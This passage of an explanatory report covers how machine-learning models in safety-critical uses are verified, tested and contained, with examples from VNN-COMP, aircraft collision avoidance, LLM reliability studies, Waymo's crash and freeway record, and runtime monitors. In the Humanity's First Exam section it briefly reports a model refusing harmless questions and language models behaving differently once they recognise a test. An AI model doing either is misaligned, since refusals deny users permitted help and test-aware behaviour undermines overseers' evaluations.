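*h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1)

*y* = *h₁* − *h₂*

Suppose the output is safe if *y* stays below 0.3. Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper bound for the value at each step of the network. The difference *x₁* − *x₂* lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and *x₁* + *x₂* − 1 also lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and *y* lies between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Because the upper bound of 0.4 is above 0.3, this calculation does not prove that the output is safe.

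The property is still true. Because ReLU changes nothing here, *y* equals (*x₁* − *x₂*) − (*x₁* + *x₂* − 1), or 1 − 2*x₂*, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval for *y* is too wide because it combines *h₁* = 0.7, which requires *x₁* = 1.1, with *h₂* = 0.3, which requires *x₁* = 0.9. Interval propagation is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one.

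Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by expressing each step as a formula in the original inputs, so that *x₁* can cancel out. A difficulty arises when the number *z* that enters a ReLU can be negative or positive, because the function bends at zero. If *z* lies between a negative *l* and a positive *u*, the method encloses the bend between two straight lines:

*αz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any *α* from 0 to 1

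Suppose *x₁* can now be as low as 0.5. Both ReLUs then receive numbers between −0.1 and 0.7, and plain intervals only give *y* ≤ 0.7. The upper line for *h₁* and the lower line for *h₂*, with *α* = 0.875, give *y* ≤ 0.9625 − 1.75*x₂*, which is at most 0.2625, so *y* is proved to stay below 0.3. With *α* = 0 the bound would be 0.7 again, so verification tools search for slopes that give tighter bounds.

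*y* also meets a stricter limit of 0.25, but the bound of 0.2625 is too high to prove this. Branch and bound can prove it by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. If *x₁* − *x₂* is zero or negative, *h₁* is zero and *y* cannot exceed zero. If it is positive, *h₁* equals *x₁* − *x₂*. Since *h₂* is never less than *x₁* + *x₂* − 1, *y* is at most 1 − 2*x₂*, which is at most 0.2. Both bounds are below 0.25, so the limit holds.

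If the tool still can't prove a case, it splits that case again, and it continues until it proves every case or finds a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Given enough time, this search can settle any such question about a ReLU network. But each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so 30 rounds can produce a billion.

### The 2025 verification competition

Research teams compare their tools every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools that ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark could total at most six hours, so a benchmark with many problems allowed only a minute or two for each. The networks had from about a hundred to 138 million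 parameters. The regular track had the 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track had nine others.

A tool earned ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earned none if it ran out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which won the regular track. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

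| Task | Numbers in each input | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
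| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The competition counts a problem as solved if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. By that measure, α,β-CROWN solved 96% of the traffic-sign problems, compared with 85% for the object detector. But it did not prove any traffic-sign network robust. Nine of the 45 problems allowed each pixel value to change by only one level, and at least seven of those nine had counterexamples. Two of the three networks read more than 95% of ordinary German test signs correctly, so high accuracy did not rule out counterexamples. Across the regular track, 1,082 of the tool's 2,575 solved problems were counterexamples.

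A counterexample gives engineers a specific input to examine, and sometimes a reason to retrain. An undecided problem provides no evidence either way.

Verification tools can also be wrong. In one image benchmark, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. At least 19 problems must therefore have had both a reported proof and a counterexample, and the organisers marked 19 of NNV's answers as incorrect after allowing for rounding differences. NNV can use a method that scales to larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so its 71 reported proofs for the object detector, ten more than α,β-CROWN's, should be treated with caution. In another benchmark, every problem had a hidden counterexample, yet two other tools reported a total of 30 false proofs.

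Kaulen and colleagues describe counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. A model proved to satisfy a property in exact arithmetic may therefore narrowly violate it on the computer where it is installed. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

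Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved. The organisers list no incorrect results for it.

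### Models with few inputs

Proofs are most useful for models with few inputs, because engineers can state properties over large, meaningful regions of input values. These regions are also easier to split into smaller ones. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller regions, while doing the same with 3,072 inputs produces so many that the count has 925 digits.

Decision-tree ensembles, the kind of model in the second version of Epic's sepsis tool, suit this approach well. Each tree compares inputs with thresholds and returns a fixed number, and the ensemble adds these numbers. Suppose one tree adds 0.5 to a bearing's risk score when vibration is above 6 mm/s, and another adds 0.3 when it is below 5 mm/s (illustrative values). Adding the two maximums gives 0.8, but no reading is both above 6 and below 5, so the true maximum is 0.5. A verifier can establish this by splitting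 the range at the thresholds, because the score stays constant between them. Large ensembles can still produce too many combinations to check.

For neural networks, the standard benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One of the benchmark's ten properties covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. A pilot can read that property and judge whether it is right. The method of Stefani and colleagues calls for at least one test in each relevant combination of input ranges, whereas a proof covers every point within those ranges.

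Early tools took from seconds to days per problem and left some unfinished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems within 116 seconds each. The network might correct a wrong advisory a second later, so the 47 counterexamples do not mean that aircraft would have collided. To check for collisions, a verifier has to include the motion of the aircraft.

The control benchmarks do include motion. For the safety certificates, the verifier has to prove that a system starting in any safe state within stated limits will stay safe. For the drone benchmark, it checks whether a controller, which has 275 parameters including its surrounding equations, keeps a simplified drone stable. The benchmark represents the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate it. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and a gust or a heavier battery could make the real drone move in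 ways the network doesn't cover.

The benchmark closest to the compressor station's vibration model comes from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, and uses a model that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of its properties concern robustness to changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 sensor values. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to stay within a given range when the readings stay within theirs. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems, and 23 of the answers were counterexamples.

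At the station, an engineer could try to prove that the model always reports at least a 20% chance of failure when the vibration reading exceeds 7 mm/s, whatever the other readings. (Both figures are illustrative.) That would rule out one kind of missed warning. But the proof would still be correct if a loose accelerometer reported 3 mm/s while the bearing shook at 9, or if the station fitted a new type of bearing that fails at 5 mm/s, which would make the limit of 7 too high.

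### Images

No one can write a formula for "this image contains a person", so verifiers instead prove that the model gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of a particular image. The proof doesn't show that the answer is right. If the model misses a technician crouching beside a shaft, a verifier might prove that it also misses the technician in every altered version.

The alterations are usually tiny. In the vision-transformer benchmark, pixel values could change by 1/255. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks, which classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Even so, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 75 of the 200 problems and proved the other 125. The benchmark's proposers had removed images that were easy to verify and those for which they could find a counterexample, so these results don't show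 how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

The object detector processed pictures 52 pixels high. In such a picture, with the camera view used earlier, a person standing 20 m away would be about four pixels high. The property was also weak, since it required only that at least one box still identify the object. A detector proved to have this property could still place several false boxes around the object.

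Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers small camera movements. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of its 100 problems, but the problems involve rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. The knock that would mislead the station's camera rotates it by three degrees, about 12,000 times as far.

Whether a proof succeeds depends less on the size of the network than on how much the input is allowed to change. VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 problems set for it. Some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

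Training a network to be easier to verify may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on a standard set of small photographs. With changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.5%. A shadow can easily change brightness by more than 8/255, which is about 3% of the full range.

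These percentages also apply only to the test images. Each new frame from the station's camera would need its own proof, which at 30 frames per second would have to finish within 33 milliseconds. The time limit in several of the competition's benchmarks was 100 seconds per image. For natural variation such as fog or posture, developers therefore rely mainly on tests, which can give statistical guarantees.

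Another approach represents natural changes with a second neural network that generates images. In one benchmark, this generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A controller then steers based on that image. The verifier treats both networks as one model with four inputs, so it can cover many positions at once. In 59 of 60 problems, α,β-CROWN proved that the controller stayed close to a simpler formula. This is closer to a real safety property than robustness to pixel noise, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway in low sun.

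### Language models

Language models are hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs, are very large and lack a specification. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input in a set like this. A language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is also more than 50,000 times the size of the image-classifying transformers in the competition.

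A general limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input does not solve the problem, because such limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of 40 layers could at most double a change, the limit for the whole model would be about a trillion times the original change. The limits are also based on distances between the numbers that represent words, and words whose numbers are close can differ in meaning. Agarwal and colleagues add that forcing the limits to be small during training weakens a model's ability to select the relevant words.

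Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a language model into a weighted automaton, a finite set of states with a number on each transition, which existing mathematical tools can analyse. Their conversion covers a transformer with one layer and needs a table with a row and a column for every short piece of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and pieces of up to two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. They have not run the method on real models.

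The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, avoids these difficulties by verifying only a small classifier. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier uses to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing their numbers. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of 1,080 problems and found counterexamples to the other 647. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a user can phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

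Another method examines what a full language model might write in response to one prompt. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate guaranteed limits on the probability that a response passes a check. Their program builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most likely unfinished one. At any point:

lower limit = total probability of finished responses that pass

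upper limit = 1 − total probability of finished responses that fail

In an illustrative case, suppose the check is whether an isolation procedure mentions valve V-3. After some time, the finished responses that mention it have a total probability of 70%, and those that omit it have 5%. The probability that the assistant mentions the valve is therefore between 70% and 95%. If the station requires 98%, the assistant has already failed for this prompt. A handful of sampled responses could easily include none that omit the valve.

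Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and checked for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same amount of computation, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method. The guarantee covers only what the chosen check tests, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A check that a draft mentions V-3, for example, would pass a draft that tells technicians to leave V-3 open.

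Long responses are harder because their probability is spread over many wordings. If each of 200 tokens in a draft has a 90% probability, the whole draft has a probability of less than one in a billion. The program can stop early if a response breaks a rule in a way that later text can't fix, such as by including forbidden text, but it must continue if the response has only left something out, because V-3, for example, could still appear in the last line.

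### Language models in small decision tasks

An exact result is possible if the task is small enough to describe completely. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) have language models choose actions in simple simulated worlds. A program describes the current state in a fixed prompt, the model replies with an action, and a second program reads the action from the reply. The verifier records every state that could follow, with its probability, and repeats the process for each new state until no more appear. Standard software then calculates the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state.

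In one world, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of which are holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into a hole, compared with 18% for a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, a version of Mistral, had zero probability of falling in, but it could reach only four squares. Even the shortest route to the goal passes through seven, so it could never finish the task. A model that always answered "up" would produce the same result, sliding back and forth along the top row.

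The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably do better. Running time is a more lasting obstacle, since the verifier has to query the model in every reachable state. In a simplified stock market, verification of one model had not finished after five hours.

The guarantee covers one model with fixed random seeds, one prompt template, one program for reading the replies and one simulated world. If someone rewords the prompt or the supplier updates the model, the verifier has to start again. The method also requires the model to choose each action from the current state alone, which excludes most conversations and most agents. Gross and colleagues replaced unreadable replies with a default action, so the program around the model can also affect the result.

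The station's isolation task could fit within these limits, because four valves and a breaker, each with two positions, have only 32 combinations. An engineer could have the language model output one action at a time and verify that it never outputs an instruction to open the pipe while V-3 is open. The result would cover a V-3 that leaks while its indicator reads "closed" only if the engineer had included leaking valves in the simulation.

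## What testing and field experience can show

Engineers have to count failures in tests and in service to learn how often real valves leak, or how often a model errs on inputs that no stated property covers, because a proof cannot establish these rates. The lower the error rate they want to demonstrate, the more trials they need, and the strictest safety targets would require more trials than anyone could run.

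### The rule of three

Suppose a model completes *n* trials without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a clean run can be luck. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

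For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The same rule works for hours of operation.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

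A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the claim of one failure in a million hours would then take 4.7 million hours of testing.

A model must also perform much better than the claim requires to be likely to pass such a test. To show that the station's camera misses at most one entry in 1,000, a team could stage 3,000 entries and require the camera to detect every one. A camera that misses one in 1,000 meets the claim but would pass only one time in 20. For a nine-in-ten chance of passing, it could miss no more than about one in 28,000.

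### When the rule misleads

The rule assumes that test conditions represent service conditions, that trials are independent and that the model stays the same. These assumptions are hard to meet for all three families of models, though for different reasons.

For predictive models, the main problem is drift. A hundred compressors running for 3.4 years provide the 3 million hours in the table, but no bearing ages more than 3.4 years during the test. If all the compressors were new at the start, the test provides no evidence of how the model handles a bearing in its tenth year. It also provides little evidence about bearings from a new supplier.

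A vision model may be used on scenes that the test left out. If six volunteers stage the 3,000 entries on two sunny days, the bound applies only to those people in that light. The trials are also far from independent, as are successive video frames.

Users can type anything into a language model, so there is no complete list of requests from which to draw a fair sample. If a model handles 3,000 test requests without a failure and the supplier then updates it, some of that evidence probably still applies to the new version, but there is no general formula for how much.

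### From a tolerable hazard to a required error rate

A safety target usually concerns an event such as a person standing beside a turning shaft. Engineers work back from it to the error rate that the model must meet. Suppose the station's owner will tolerate one missed entry in 1,000 years if the camera replaces the guard. With 200 entries a year, the camera may miss no more than one in 200,000. Showing this would take 600,000 clean entries, or 3,000 years of normal traffic. If the owner keeps an independent safeguard that fails on one demand in 100, the camera may miss one entry in 2,000, and 6,000 clean entries would be enough. (These figures are illustrative.)

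A similar calculation set the target for Pai's aircraft camera, which may miss a "no entry" sign in no more than two of every 10,000 taxi operations. A faulty alert counts as a minor failure, and aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. The analysis used a fault tree, which divides a hazard's allowed rate among its possible causes, to set a limit of four missed signs per 10,000 flights. It then halved this limit, assuming that an aircraft meets two signs per flight.

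The failure counts as minor because the pilot is also looking for the signs and the camera only adds a warning. If the aircraft relied on the camera alone, the budget would be smaller and the detector would have to be better. Pai calculates the number of independent test images from this formula:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the tolerated error in the estimate and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Halving *ε* quadruples the number of images, so a design with little margin needs many more images to test.

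### Covering the operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. A large test set can leave most of it untested. Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), measured this for the collision-avoidance system whose inputs they divided into ranges. There were 55.3 million combinations of inputs when they included the system's previous advice to the pilot as a fifth variable. They reduced these to 192,000 by ignoring that advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

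Physics then removed another 60%. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and a near-collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With *t* seconds until the aircraft are closest, only gaps up to this size can lead to one:

largest relevant gap = 100 + (3,200/60) × *t* feet, up to the system's limit of 1,500 feet

With ten seconds left, for example, a gap of more than 633 feet is safe. The researchers also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations to test.

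Stefani and colleagues' data from earlier simulations had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. More than two thirds of all the combinations in the data were ones the method had ruled out as irrelevant. They expected low coverage, because nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD. The useful result is a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

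Even full coverage would miss every encounter with a climbing or descending aircraft, because the combinations include only level flight. Those encounters can be dangerous, whereas the cases excluded by the physical limits are harmless. One successful test per combination is also weak evidence, because by the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% within each combination takes about 300 tests without a failure, or 23 million in total.

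Coverage does not require the test data to contain common conditions more often than rare ones. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, address this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the expected share of each condition, *P*, with its share in the test data, *Q*:

divergence = Σ *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

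The divergence is zero when the shares match. Suppose the station expects clear views in 70% of entries, poor light in 20% and dust on the lens in 10%, while its test pictures have 90%, 9% and 1%. The divergence is then 0.21, which is moderate on the researchers' suggested scale and means the station should add more pictures with poor light and dust. They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test for large data sets because, with so much data, even a trivial mismatch can be statistically significant.

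The method checks one variable at a time. A test set could have the right share of dark pictures and the right share of crouching people, but no picture of someone crouching in the dark. Engineers therefore need to check combinations as well.

### Simulation

A computer can run 23 million simulated encounters, and it can stage events that would be too dangerous with people, such as a fall against a turning shaft. It can also concentrate on rare conditions. Engineers then combine the results according to how often each condition occurs:

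overall failure rate = Σ (share of condition *i* × failure rate in condition *i*)

Suppose dust covers the station's lens in 2% of entries, and the camera misses 4% of people when the lens is dusty but 0.02% when it is clean. Overall, the camera misses one person in 1,000, and four fifths of the misses come from dust. A random sample of 3,000 entries would include only about 60 with a dusty lens, whereas a simulator can produce 10,000 such entries.

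The result depends on the assumed share of dusty entries. If a dry summer raises it from 2% to 10%, the camera misses one entry in about 240, even though the model has not changed. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

The simulated dust must also affect the camera as real dust does, because running more trials will not correct errors caused by unrealistic dust. Engineers can check this by recreating real recordings in the simulator and comparing the model's errors on both. This check covers only recorded conditions, so engineers can be least confident in the simulator for rare events, where it is most useful.

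### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new forecast. Suppose the station has forecasts of remaining life for 99 bearings that the model did not see in training, together with their actual lives. An engineer sorts the sizes of the 99 errors from smallest to largest. With *n* past cases and an accepted failure rate *α*, the method selects the error in position *k*:

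*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

For 90% coverage, *k* is 90. If the 90th error is 12 days and the model forecasts 40 days for a new bearing, the range is 28 to 52 days.

The guarantee holds because, if the new bearing is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore at least 90%. This is true for any model, but a poor model will produce ranges too wide to be useful.

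The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. A new type of bearing violates this assumption. Maintenance also violates it if the 99 bearings include only those that crews allowed to fail, because crews may have replaced the most worrying ones early.

Coverage is also an average. If nine in ten bearings are of a common type with 95% coverage, the rest could have only 45% and overall coverage would still be 90%. Engineers can calibrate each type separately, but they need enough past cases of each. Strict guarantees also need many cases. A finite range with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999.

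For a classifier, the method returns a set of possible classes instead of a range. A camera's classifier might return "person or trolley", and a cautious rule would stop the shaft whichever it was.

### Statistical reliability of language models

A supervisor who plans to use the isolation assistant all year needs to know how often it will fail. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, for a stated mix of tasks. Its method combines test results with a range of prior beliefs about the model and produces a range of reliability estimates.

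The mix of tasks can change the result more than the choice of model. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. If nine tenths of the work resembles the easier test, its expected accuracy is about 87%. If nine tenths resembles the harder test, it is about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so the same change in mix lowers its expected accuracy only from about 89% to 85%. Both models are now old, but a newer model's benchmark score can mislead a buyer in the same way if the supplier's benchmark has a different mix of tasks from the buyer's work.

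Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, so they based the mix in their main results on benchmark sizes. Their totals therefore illustrate the method and do not predict any company's experience. The station could get a better mix by sampling its own log of requests.

The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. In a long conversation, an early mistake can affect later answers, and in an agent's work each step depends on the one before. The researchers think these uses need fundamentally different models of reliability. A count of correct single answers may therefore be a poor measure of how reliably an agent isolates equipment, updates a work order and closes a permit in one session.

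### Humanity's First Exam

A model can answer a question correctly and then fail when someone repeats or slightly changes it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran 18 models six times on every question. They then calculated how often a model would get 16 correct answers in a group by answering each of the four questions correctly four times.

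| Model | One try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematics and rules | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

The five best models each answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average on the stricter consistency measure was 85.8%. Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on consistency. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.

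Astra's errors cluster on a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. It therefore gets all 16 answers to a question right much more often than the 70% or so expected if its errors were independent. Asking it the same question four times adds little protection, because at least one of the four answers is correct for 97.9% of questions, compared with 97.8% for a single try.

Changing the question reveals more than repeating it. When one of the 12 best models made any errors in a group of four questions, it usually made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A team testing the station's assistant should therefore vary the wording and the drawings as well as repeat each request.

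Visual perception errors caused 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rules, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. An assistant that reads valve positions from a drawing depends on vision, the weaker ability.

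Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these percentages do not estimate error rates in ordinary work. The benchmark is better evidence of how errors repeat and where they occur. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

Language models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, which weakens test results as evidence of behaviour in use.

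### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the largest bodies of field evidence for any safety-critical system that uses machine learning. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
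|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48%.

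Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury comparison has no such adjustment, so under-reporting cannot explain its result.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles in 67.1 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes there is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. Waymo also had none in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the "100% fewer" crashes reported for Atlanta could be due to chance.

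According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It also found that Waymo had far fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, 68% fewer across four markets, though its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover more miles and a different kind of crash.

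Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, where its cars had serious trouble in 2026. On 18 May, some drove into active construction zones. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports the recall that followed in June, after several cars had passed ramp closures. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

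The next day, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the department cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

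On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other concerns cars that fail to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo was still working on a remedy on 30 November. The company reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November.

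### How a good average can hide a serious failure

Waymo's low crash rate and its freeway failures are compatible. A crash rate counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone leaves it unchanged. Even when such an entry does injure someone, the average hardly moves. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 67 injury crashes. It also meets 1,000 closed freeway lanes, enters 50 of them and injures a worker once. The injury rate rises from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, still 82% below the human benchmark. But the cars drive into one in 20 of the closed lanes they meet, and the people working there bear nearly all of that risk. (These figures are illustrative.)

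Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake in the same place, whereas one distracted driver may enter a closed lane while the next driver stops. On 9 November, three cars with the same software entered a closed lane at the same cones. Those entries were not three independent trials, and more cars on that road could have meant more entries.

The November update shows how slowly field evidence accumulates. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If traffic and closures stayed the same, Waymo would have needed about four weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the update had at least halved the rate, but it had only three days.

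Supporters of Waymo can argue that each restriction sends some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. This argument is strong for city streets, but the crash comparison doesn't apply to freeways, so it cannot show that Waymo's cars are safer than people there. California's order let city service continue and removed the cars from the roads where they had failed again after an attempted fix.

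## Containing errors: monitors, independent protection and human checks

California's order restricted where Waymo's cars could drive but did not correct their software. Engineers can build similar restrictions into equipment, so that a simple component they have verified limits what an unverified model can do. The component may be a few lines of code, a relay or a spring-loaded valve, and engineers can verify it in the conventional way, by testing it against written requirements.

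Suppose the compressor station's owner adds a learned model that sets the outlet pressure to save fuel. The pipe can withstand 75 bar, and engineers want the pressure to stay below 70. (All numbers about the station are again illustrative.)

### Limits, backup controllers and trips

The simplest restriction is a limit on the output. Software passes on the model's pressure target if it lies between 55 and 65 bar, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest permitted value. A target of 90 bar becomes 65, whatever caused it. But a target of 64 bar passes even if a customer downstream has just closed a valve and the pressure is already climbing.

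A safety filter also takes the state of the plant into account. Du and Chan list such filters among the mechanisms that can check a language model's output before it affects a plant. One type, a control barrier function, lets the plant approach a limit only at a speed that shrinks with the remaining margin. For pressure *p*, the filter could require:

rate of pressure rise ≤ 0.05 × (70 − *p*) bar per second

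The pressure may then rise by up to 0.5 bar per second at 60 bar, 0.1 at 68 and not at all at 70. The filter changes the model's command only when the command would break this rule, and then as little as possible. The guarantee depends on a correct pressure reading and on valves that can act fast enough.

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them. It can also hand control to a backup controller, which may waste fuel but behaves in ways that engineers have verified. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent harm:

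switching pressure = limit − fastest rise × (detection delay + time the backup needs)

If the pressure can rise by 0.3 bar per second, the monitor takes 2 seconds to react and the backup needs 10 seconds to stop the rise, the monitor must switch to the backup at 66.4 bar. The model should regain control only after the pressure has stayed well below that level for a while; otherwise the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. A backup is essential where stopping is not safe, as in an aircraft in flight. The backup in Uber's test car was a person, and the car first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact.

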